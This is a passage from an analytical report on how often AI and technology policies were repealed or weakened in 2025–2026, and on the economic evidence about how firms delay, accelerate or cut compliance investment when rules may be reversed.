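| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | State statute | Mostly Democratic legislature, Democratic governor | Narrowed; starts January 1, 2027 | About 350 so far | No |
| Order on testing advanced models, June 2, 2026 | Executive order | Trump | In force | 186 so far | – |
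| Remote access to chips, November 19, 2026 | Rule | Trump's Commerce Department | In force | 16 so far | – |

The number of days for each Biden policy mostly reflects when his officials finished it. The five policies ended or changed 0, 73, 73, 113 and 134 days after Trump's inauguration.

### What outlived Biden's order

Biden's October 2023 executive order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to rewrite two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make developers' reports routine, but never finished it.

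The first memorandum told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems, and test and monitor any system that affected people's rights or safety. The replacement dropped most of the language on discrimination by algorithms. It kept the chief AI officers, the lists and a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems, and gave agencies another year to put the safeguards in place. A count of repeals would include this memorandum, although much of its content is still policy.

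The AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency, changed in a similar way. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national-security risks and foreign AI systems. It still tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this testing began under Biden. The testing, which companies had agreed to, has therefore lasted better than the rest of Biden's policy.

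Turnover doesn't always end an AI order. Biden left Trump's own 2019 and 2020 orders on AI in place for his whole term.

### A chip rule dropped by press release

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's most ambitious AI regulation. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licences to export advanced chips around the world. It also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it five days before Biden left office, and firms were due to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025.

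Two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but it did not formally withdraw the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had "announced" a rescission in the web version and "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the federal rulebook.

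GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce objected that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO distinguished this from a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting people who cross the border illegally, which changed the department's priorities without changing anyone's legal duties, whereas Commerce had suspended a whole set of licensing duties for every exporter. On this reasoning, Congress could use the Act to cancel a blanket policy of non-enforcement, though the president whose administration adopted the policy could veto the resolution.

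Exporters meanwhile had to rely on a press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government has five years to bring export cases, so firms that had ignored the rule could face legal risk as long as it had not been formally repealed. Commerce sent a repeal to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

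The formal repeal came 555 days after the press release, on November 19, 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau removed the 2025 rule's worldwide licensing requirement and its control on model weights, and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau kept two parts of the rule: a licence exemption for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of American controls over chips that foreign firms make with American technology.

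The repeal also returned partway to Biden's approach. It added licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies that report their shipments. The commerce secretary can add more countries. A second Biden-era rule, which the same agency published a day after the Diffusion Rule, requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The bureau kept that presumption and left some chip designers with fewer ways around it. Trump's officials probably strengthened this rule while abandoning the Diffusion Rule because it was aimed mainly at China, whereas the Diffusion Rule also restricted sales to friendly countries.

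### Changes of direction under one president

Trump's AI policy also changed a good deal during 2026, without a change in political control. In January the bureau loosened its controls on sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. In November it made chips harder for Chinese companies to access by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to firms based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such firms have 90 days to get a licence. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the new requirement the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief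 executive.

In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their frontier models, the most capable AI systems, up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had backed away from signing an order the month before, and Roll Call (2026) described the final version as the result of a debate inside the administration.

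Trump issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in June 2026, 498 days after he revoked Biden's AI order. In its opening section, he still claimed credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Both orders cover testing, but Biden's required developers to report, while Trump's invites them to take part. Trump's order also told agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and to set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

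In September Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order matters for tracking reversals mainly because federal rules since then, including the November rule on chips, use "SI" where earlier rules use "AI".

### Three state laws

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis stated reservations when he signed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lawmakers tried and failed to amend it in the regular 2025 session, and that August they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

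According to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing among other things that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to change what their models produce. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, in the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by pushing developers to discriminate and by letting them do so to promote diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

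The judge paused the case on April 27, before ruling on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general had jointly requested the pause because the legislature might change the law. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It removes the duty of care and several other obligations, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the new law to keep shaping state regulation because it still covers a wide range of decisions.

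Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers from the signing to the repeal, so turnover in Colorado did not cause the repeal. Federal turnover may have contributed. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from both the federal government and the governor. But Governor Polis had disliked the law from the start, and lawmakers had already postponed it eight months before the Justice Department went to court. A bipartisan committee recommended the new text, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the people who passed the law changed their minds.

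California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has fared better than Colorado's original act. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act covers similar ground, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both laws are much narrower than Colorado's because they apply to a few AI developers rather than to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords.

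### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Washington have tried since 2025 to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has not passed any of their general proposals. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of the budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. In November Republican leaders tried again, this time looking to add preemption to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The final bill left it out.

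Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so these measures work only if courts agree or states give way. The Justice Department intervened in Colorado four months later. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since the order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

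The proposals in Congress became narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September Congress had not acted, and some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Rijo thinks the Democratic victory in November ended Republicans' chances of passing preemption for at least two years.

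### Europe delayed its own law

The EU's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants, mark school exams or assess loan applications as high-risk. Companies that make or use them were supposed to meet the main requirements from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. The requirements for stand-alone systems now start 16 months later, on December 2, 2027. Systems built into products such as lifts and toys already had until August 2027 under the original act, and now have a further 12 months, until August 2, 2028.

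Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and she still leads it. Elections in 2024 moved the European Parliament to the right, which may have made the delay easier to pass. The official reason for the delay was that companies would not have had the technical standards and guidelines they needed in time, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

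The same law made the AI Act stricter in places. It banned some further uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed delaying the watermarking requirement for AI-generated content until February 2, 2027, but legislators delayed it only until December 2, 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Act should therefore be counted as delayed and partly changed rather than repealed.

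### The reversal rate by instrument

The next table groups the 13 policies by instrument. A policy "faced turnover" if another party later took control of the government that made it. "Weakened" covers policies that officials redirected, narrowed or delayed without repealing them.

| Instrument | Policies | Faced turnover | Repealed | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
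| White House memoranda | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Agency programme | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Federal rules | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| State statutes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU statute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

New officials repealed four of the six policies that faced turnover (67%) and weakened another. Of the seven that did not face turnover, Colorado repealed one (14%), and New York and the EU weakened two others. Repeal was more common after turnover, as one would expect, but the numbers are tiny. If the six were a random sample of AI policies, the 95% confidence interval for the repeal rate would run from about 22% to 96%. A 100% repeal rate means almost nothing for a type of policy with only one example, such as the executive order.

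These six policies are neither a random sample nor independent of one another. They are among the best-known AI policies of Biden's term, and less prominent ones may have lasted better, as the rule for chip factories did. The same administration decided whether to keep each of the six, and the two memoranda changed because Trump had already revoked the order behind them. Counting consent orders would add Rytr's, which the FTC set aside, and several from other AI cases, which the new majority kept.

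Political control has not yet changed in any of the governments that passed the four statutes, so they don't yet test the general finding that statutes are harder to reverse than rules and orders. Colorado repealed its statute before it took effect, even though the party that passed it was still in power.

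## Do firms delay investment when they expect a rule to be reversed?

Firms often delay investment, especially when the equipment is expensive and has little use without the rule. In the clearest case, coal plants in three states that had a chance of escaping a 2005 pollution rule cut pollution by 13% less than similar plants in other states. Firms are less likely to wait when early action earns them something they would keep after a repeal. Most of the evidence comes from American power companies, whose investments are large and easy to observe.

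### The option value of waiting

A firm that buys compliance equipment usually can't recover the cost if the rule disappears. The option value of waiting is what the firm gains by postponing the purchase until it knows whether the rule will last. Ben Bernanke set out the general argument in a 1983 article on investment and the business cycle, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

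Suppose the equipment costs 100 now. A firm that waits a year pays 10 in penalties in the meantime. If the rule survives, the firm then has to install the equipment in a hurry, for 130. If officials reverse the rule, it buys nothing. Call the probability of reversal q and ignore discounting. Waiting costs 10 + 130(1 − q) on average, so investing now is cheaper when

100 < 10 + 130(1 − q)

If investing now costs the firm 100, it is cheaper on average than waiting when the chance of reversal is below about 31%. At a 20% chance, waiting costs 114 on average, so the firm should invest now. At a 50% chance, waiting costs 75 on average, so the firm saves 25 by waiting.

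If there would still be demand for the equipment after a repeal, from a state, a customer or a foreign market, it might keep 40 of its value. Investing now would then cost 100 − 40q on average, and the threshold would rise to about 44%. In 2017 Congress cancelled 41% of the rules that its members targeted. A firm facing those odds should invest now if the equipment would keep that value, but wait if it would have no other use. Congress cancelled under 2% of all late rules that year, far below either threshold.

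The other numbers matter as much. Each row below changes one number in the original example.

| What changes | Invest now if the chance of reversal is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| The equipment keeps 40 of its value after a repeal | 44% |
| The agency stops enforcing, so waiting brings no penalties | 23% |
| Waiting costs 50 instead of 10 | 62% |
| A later retrofit costs 100 instead of 130 | 10% |

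A new administration can therefore lead more firms to delay investment by not collecting penalties, even if it leaves the rule unchanged. Their delay then makes repeal easier to justify, as it does when an agency suspends a rule before repealing it.

The example assumes that the firm has 100 to spend. According to *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023), firms short of cash invest less in pollution control and release more toxic pollution, and uncertainty about future rules worsens both problems. One of the paper's two measures of uncertainty is whether a state had a close election for governor, so it is the most direct evidence here on political turnover. The other studies rely mainly on lawsuits, earlier repeals and expiring subsidies.

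### Coal plants waiting for a court

In May 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. From 2010, plants under its sulphur dioxide programme would have to give up two permits for each ton they emitted instead of one. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the EPA should have left them out because their pollution did not significantly affect other states. The D.C. Circuit ruled in December 2008 that Minnesota was exempt and the other two were not. For three and a half years, plants in the three states did not know whether they would have to comply.

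Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared 81 coal-fired units in the three states with 880 in other covered states and 200 outside the rule. A plant could install a scrubber to cut its sulphur emissions, which is expensive and permanent, switch to coal with less sulphur, or keep polluting and buy more permits. The theory predicts that a plant unsure whether the rule will apply to it will avoid the scrubber.

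Units in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than those in other covered states to install a scrubber by 2009. They seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. In 2010, when roughly enough time had passed since the ruling to build a scrubber, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to install one. None of the nine Minnesota units without scrubbers added one in 2010 or 2011. This timing suggests that the plants were waiting for the ruling rather than having decided against scrubbers.

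The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), puts the extra cost of complying, in hindsight, at $124 million. Plants in Florida and Texas bought permits they could have avoided by building sooner, while plants in Minnesota saved money by waiting. The estimate covers only the extra uncertainty in those three states. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule, which the court blocked in July 2008 and reinstated in December, so the comparison plants faced some uncertainty too.

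Waiting was much more common at plants that sold power at market prices. Regulated utilities can often recover the cost of a scrubber, plus a return, through customers' rates, so they lose less if the rule is overturned. In Dorsey's working paper, emission cuts fell short by about a third as much at regulated units as at unregulated ones. All of the unregulated units in the three states were in Texas.

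### What owners believed about the mercury rule

Power plants had until 2016 at the latest to meet the 2012 Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, working paper 2024; *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) estimates how likely plant owners thought it was that the EPA would enforce them. It covers 310 coal generators in the eastern United States that sold power at market prices. Of these, 93 were in states with their own limits on toxic emissions, which few people had challenged in court, and 217 faced only the federal standards. The researchers used the state group to see how owners behave when they are sure a rule will apply. They then inferred the beliefs of owners in the federal group from how differently that group behaved, after adjusting for costs, fuel prices and other conditions.

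| Year | Estimated belief that the EPA would enforce | Installed controls | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| 2013 | 74% | 1 | 18 |
| 2014 | 43% | 2 | 7 |
| 2015 | 100% | 9 | 21 |

Generators' estimated confidence that the rule would be enforced was lowest when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Nine generators installed controls or closed in 2014, and 30 did so the next year. The researchers derived their estimates of confidence partly from these same decisions, so the estimates are not independent evidence of delay. They are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 2014 runs from about 8% to 78%, and the researchers advise caution about the 2012 figure.

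Most owners complied by closing their generators, which is also hard to undo, so uncertainty about the rule can reduce pollution as well as increase it. Suppose an owner expects a generator to earn $50 million if it stays open, but there is a 50% chance that it will need $200 million of equipment. Staying open would lose $50 million on average, so the owner closes it. If the court ruled before the owner had to decide, the generator would stay open half the time. A generator expected to earn $150 million would stay open while the outcome is unknown, but would close half the time if the court ruled first.

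Cheap natural gas had pushed many coal generators close to closing in those years. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that settling the question in 2012, with the same average chance of enforcement, would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion. It would also have raised sulphur dioxide emissions by 6.6%, at a cost to society of between $652 million and $1.78 billion. The uncertainty probably reduced pollution slightly because some owners closed plants that they would have kept if they had known the rule would fail.

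Owners also change how they run the plants they already have. After the Supreme Court unexpectedly blocked the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7.7% relative to gas plants, according to *Short Circuited* (McKinley, 2025), a University of Chicago dissertation. McKinley's explanation is that owners who expect a rule to end a plant's life use the plant harder while they can, and use it less when the threat recedes. Low gas prices in 2016 could account for some of the decline, but McKinley also found a 7.5% fall in the use of coal plants when cheaper plants were available, in a test that controlled for fuel prices.

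### States with a record of repeal

Many states have renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity companies to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and sunlight. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether companies built less under these standards in states that had already reversed a different electricity policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them had repealed those laws by 2007.

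Early figures in *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011) cover 1990 to 2010. In states with no repeal, average new renewable capacity rose from 28 megawatts a year before the standard to 204 afterwards. In states with a repeal, it rose from 45 to 108, a 64% smaller increase. A gap remained after Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, demand, the make-up of the legislature and other differences between states.

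A past repeal deterred companies only when they depended on the state's own standard. It cancelled almost nine-tenths of the extra building that normally followed from unmet demand under that standard, but it had no detectable effect on building to meet demand from the wider region. A company that could sell to other states had less to lose if its own state changed its policy, so the regional market worked like the 40 of retained value in the example.

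The sample has only 26 yearly observations of repeal states after their standards began. Companies that avoided those states may have built elsewhere instead of waiting. The result is good evidence that a reputation for reversal reduces investment in a state, but weaker evidence that it delays investment across the country.

### When the threat of reversal speeds up investment

Wind developers hurried to build when they thought a federal subsidy was about to end. The production tax credit pays a wind farm for each unit of electricity it produces in its first ten years. Congress repeatedly set the credit to expire and then renewed it, sometimes after it had lapsed. A farm that started production before the deadline kept its ten years of payments even if Congress didn't renew the credit.

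*The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen 2024) estimates that wind developers deciding in 2011 saw only about a 30% chance of renewal. If they had been certain of renewal, they would have started 53% fewer projects that year and about 24% more in each year from 2012 to 2018. The total would have been roughly the same, but the farms built later would have had better turbines. Chen estimates that the rush cost society $5.9 billion in lost benefits.

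Whether a threatened policy delays or speeds up investment therefore depends on what a firm keeps if it acts early. A scrubber is of little use to a firm if the rule disappears, so the firm waits. A subsidy that pays out for ten years gives the firm a reason to invest before the repeal. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, a theoretical study of guaranteed prices for renewable power, similarly concludes that a likelier or larger price cut makes investors willing to build sooner.

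### Firms that invested anyway

Some firms invest early even in equipment that a policy change could make less valuable. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) studied German power companies under the European Union's carbon market, which requires large emitters to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The companies in their case study, which produced 80% of the country's power, did not necessarily postpone investment, although they knew little about the market's later terms.

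The researchers give three reasons. Some companies wanted to secure resources before their competitors did, some could combine the investment with others already under way, and some were under social pressure to cut emissions. Each reason either gives companies more to lose by waiting or makes the investment worth something without the policy, which raises the threshold in the example. A case study can show that these motives exist, but not how much more the companies would have spent if the rules had been settled.

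Firms that invest early can still be hurt when a rule comes into doubt. The steelmaker Salzgitter and the cement company Heidelberg Materials have invested billions in cleaner production. Their share prices fell sharply in 2026 when politicians cast doubt on the European carbon market, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty*.

Brooke Wang finds in a working paper that American firms adopt more pollution controls when uncertainty about climate policy rises. Polluting firms also face more EPA penalties and higher compliance costs then, and large investors sell more of their shares. If these pressures raised the cost of waiting from 10 to 50, the firm in the example would invest unless the chance of reversal exceeded 62%. Firms may also expect stricter rules in uncertain periods, so Wang's finding doesn't contradict Dorsey's, which concerns plants that had become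 less likely to face a rule.

### Will the rule survive, and how strict will it be?

Uncertainty about whether a rule will survive affects firms differently from uncertainty about how strict it will be. Dorsey points out that the classic theory concerns wider swings in an investment's payoff around the same average, whereas most policy uncertainty is about whether a fixed policy will take effect. When a rule becomes less likely to survive, the average payoff from complying also falls, so firms would invest less even if they could not delay the decision.

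This drop in the average payoff can matter more than the uncertainty. Chen simulated telling wind developers whether the subsidy would be renewed before they decided, while keeping the average chance of renewal the same. That recovered only 14% of the loss. The other 86% came from developers' low expectations of renewal.

Firms can also wait when they are certain that a rule will survive but unsure how strict it will be. Suppose a lenient standard would need equipment costing 60 and a strict one would need equipment costing 140, and the two are equally likely. A firm that waits a year pays 10 in penalties and then buys the right equipment, spending 110 on average. Buying now would cost 140 for the strict version, or an average of 130 for the lenient one, because half the time the firm would have to start again. But if the firm could upgrade the lenient version for 80, buying it now would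 cost 100 on average, which is less than waiting. Firms that are unsure how strict a rule will be therefore have reason to choose equipment they can extend, whereas those that doubt the rule will survive have reason to choose equipment with other uses.

An experiment published by the research network EconPol isolated the effect of uncertainty about how strict a policy will be. It asked 830 German manufacturers to judge hypothetical green investments under randomly chosen carbon prices, with varying ranges of uncertainty around each price. The average firm rejected the project at an expected price of €50 a tonne and clearly favoured it at €175. Widening the range from zero to plus or minus 100% cancelled the whole gain from the higher price. Firms that found climate policy credible were also far more willing to invest than firms that did not, and the difference between the two groups was larger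 than the full effect of price. But the researchers did not assign credibility at random, so the firms that trusted the policy may have differed in other ways.

Uncertainty about the size of a subsidy has a similar effect. *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* (Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, 2023) found that Chinese firms did less green research when weather-driven changes in air pollution made local subsidies less predictable. Unlike the wind developers, these firms did not know how much support they would get if they acted.

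In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) built an index from newspaper coverage and found that higher uncertainty about climate policy reduces output and raises prices across the economy. Investment and research spending fall more at firms with greater exposure to climate change. Because the index rises with disputes over new proposals as well as threats to existing rules, the study is better evidence that policy uncertainty harms the economy than of how firms respond to a likely repeal.

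## What do firms do with compliance and safety work after a rule is withdrawn?

Firms tend to keep equipment they have already paid for and cut work they must pay for every year, such as testing and monitoring. In a July 2018 letter, American power companies urged the EPA to keep the 2012 mercury limits, which had cost them an estimated $18 billion or more, and to consider letting some plants test their emissions less often.

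When a rule is withdrawn, a firm can save only money it has not yet spent. Suppose a plant has spent $100 million on filters that cost $2 million a year to run, plus $1 million a year for tests and reports. Switching off the filters would save $2 million a year, but the firm cannot recover the $100 million. It may leave them running if a state still requires them or if it expects the rule to return. The tests and reports do little except prove compliance, so they are the easiest to cut. Salaries are also recurring costs, so a safety programme that consists mainly of staff is more likely to be cut than one that consists mainly of equipment.

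### Utilities that wanted to keep the mercury rule

The Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of power companies, signed the letter with three national utility associations, another industry group and two unions while Trump's EPA was reconsidering the legal finding behind the mercury limits. By then, every plant the rule covered had complied. Owners had added controls to 87.4 gigawatts of coal plants, 29% of the 2014 total, and could not reopen the plants they had closed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), American Electric Power shut nearly 7,300 megawatts of capacity in 2015 and 2016, and since 2011 had spent more than $1 billion on the mercury limits and other air rules.

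Regulated utilities had another reason to defend the rule. Many state regulators were still reviewing whether to let them recover the cost through customers' rates, and a repeal could have made it harder to argue that customers should pay. Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reported that American Electric Power and Duke Energy were among the companies that said they could not recoup the money. The companies also wrote that states were relying on the controls in their air-quality plans. The Clean Energy Group and its allies repeated the request to keep the rule the next year.

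The industry took a different view of the 2024 amendments, whose costs still lay ahead. The amendments tightened the limits on particles, required plants to monitor them continuously, and removed an easier standard for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the February 2026 repeal undid all three changes. The EPA expects the repeal to save $670 million in compliance costs. APPA, the association of community-owned utilities and one of the signers in 2018, welcomed the repeal, noting that the existing controls would stay and that plants emitting less than half the limit for three years could again test their chimneys less often.

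A firm can also keep equipment but stop using it. Many coal plants have a system that injects ammonia into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Under the trading programmes that covered eastern states, a plant could run this system or buy a permit for each ton it emitted. *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units* (McNevin, 2015) compared the two costs. Removing a ton of nitrogen oxides takes roughly a ton of ammonia.

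| Period | Permits to emit one ton | Ammonia to remove one ton | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2008 | About $2,000 | About $340 | Run the equipment |
| August 2011 to 2014 | Under $100 | About $470 | Buy permits |

Plants used their pollution-control equipment less as permits became cheaper. By 2014, units with the equipment among the region's 200 largest emitters were releasing nitrogen oxides at an average of 3.3 times their best past rate. Two of the five units that McNevin lists as representative had higher rates than before they installed the equipment. He estimates the avoidable pollution at more than 290,000 tons over five summers.

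Permit prices collapsed in this case because there were too many permits, not because the rule had been repealed. Cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity also reduced the plants' income. But a firm whose rule has been repealed faces the same choice about whether to run its controls, with a permit price of zero. The number of plants with controls installed is therefore a poor guide to pollution after a repeal, unless the controls are cheap to run or another rule requires them.

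### Carmakers chose sides, then most of them lost money

Carmakers split in 2019, while Trump's EPA was preparing to loosen Obama's vehicle standards. In July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting greenhouse-gas emissions through the 2026 model year. The terms covered every car they sold in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. Volvo had joined by the time the state completed the deals in August 2020. General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller carmakers went to court in October 2019 to support the administration against California, according to PBS NewsHour's *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California* (2019).

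Both groups of automakers said they wanted certainty. California promised its partners the certainty they needed to invest, while their rivals wanted the "certainty of one national program", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Automakers swerve, side with Trump against California lawsuit*. The automakers that signed California's deal accepted tougher terms than the federal government was about to require. In return, CalMatters (2020) reported, they got an extra year and more flexibility, and avoided the stricter rules that might apply if California won in court.

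The value of that insurance depended on the next election. GM dropped out of the lawsuit in November 2020, within three weeks of Biden's victory. In June 2022 the five signers went to court to defend California's authority, according to the Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2022).

Electric vehicles were a much bigger bet on policy. GM had invested in them partly to meet emission and fuel-economy rules that were due to tighten until 2032, according to WardsAuto. In 2025 Congress and the new administration removed much of that pressure and ended the tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers. Michigan Public (2025) reported GM's first charge, $1.6 billion, two weeks after the credit expired. The table gives the largest write-downs (reductions in the stated value of a company's investments), together with related costs such as payments to suppliers.

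| Carmaker | Position in 2019 | Announced | Total charge | Part expected in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | Backed the rollback, as Fiat Chrysler | February 2026 | $26.5 billion | About $7.7 billion |
| Ford | Signed with California | December 2025 | $19.5 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Honda | Signed with California | March 2026 | $15.7 billion | Up to $10.7 billion |
| GM | Backed the rollback | October 2025 and January 2026 | $7.6 billion | At least $4.2 billion |
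| Volkswagen, mainly Porsche | Signed with California | September 2025 | $6 billion | – |

The figures come from Parodi's *Global Carmakers Book $55 Billion Hit From EV Rollback* (2026), Fortune (2026) for GM's total, Ford for its own cash costs, and Autocar Professional's *The $72 Billion EV Retreat* for Honda. They add up to about $75 billion. Autocar Professional's total is $72.2 billion because it uses smaller numbers for GM and Porsche. The side a company took in 2019 didn't protect it from these losses.

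The abandoned projects still needed a lot more spending, which is why these write-downs seem to contradict the prediction that firms keep what they have already paid for. A mercury filter cuts emissions as soon as it is running, whereas a half-finished electric model still needs a factory, suppliers and a buyer for every car. Honda cancelled models just before mass production, after it had committed large budgets. GM cut planned capacity but kept making the electric cars it already sold, for which most of the one-off spending was over. The distinction between one-off and recurring costs is therefore most useful for predicting what firms do with finished projects. With unfinished projects, the money still to be spent matters more than the money already spent.

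Regulation was only one cause. S&P Global quotes Ford blaming weak demand and high costs as well as regulatory changes, and Stellantis's chief executive said the company had overestimated the pace of the energy transition. Parodi also points to price wars in China. The American tax credit clearly mattered, though. Sales of GM's electric Equinox fell 92.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while electric cars took 29% of registrations in Europe, which had kept its mandates (Popa, 2026, *GM's Q3 sales drop 5.5% as its electric models collapse*). The fall is probably exaggerated, because a year earlier buyers were rushing to claim the credit before it ended.

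### Broadband providers kept the cheap promises

After the FCC voted in December 2017 to repeal net neutrality, large providers promised to go on treating websites equally in most respects. Axios' *What internet firms are saying now that net neutrality is no more* (2018) reports that AT&T and Verizon said they did not block or slow content, but neither ruled out selling websites faster delivery. T-Mobile declined to comment.

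In April 2017, when the FCC's chairman announced plans to repeal the net neutrality rules, Comcast still promised not to sell paid fast lanes. Quartz compared old versions of Comcast's website and found that the pledge had gone by November. On the day the repeal took effect in June 2018, Comcast said it still had no plans to sell fast lanes. AT&T and Verizon said the same, but Charter promised only not to block or slow traffic, according to the Benton Institute's *Comcast, AT&T, Verizon say they have no paid prioritization plans*.

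A ban on blocking websites costs a provider almost nothing, since few customers would accept blocking anyway, but a ban on fast lanes costs it the money it could earn each year from selling them. The companies kept their commitment not to block websites and left themselves room to sell fast lanes, as the distinction between past and recurring costs would predict. Comcast described its promises as binding because the FTC can act against a company that breaks its word. That protects customers only while the promise stands, and Comcast had already rewritten one of its promises.

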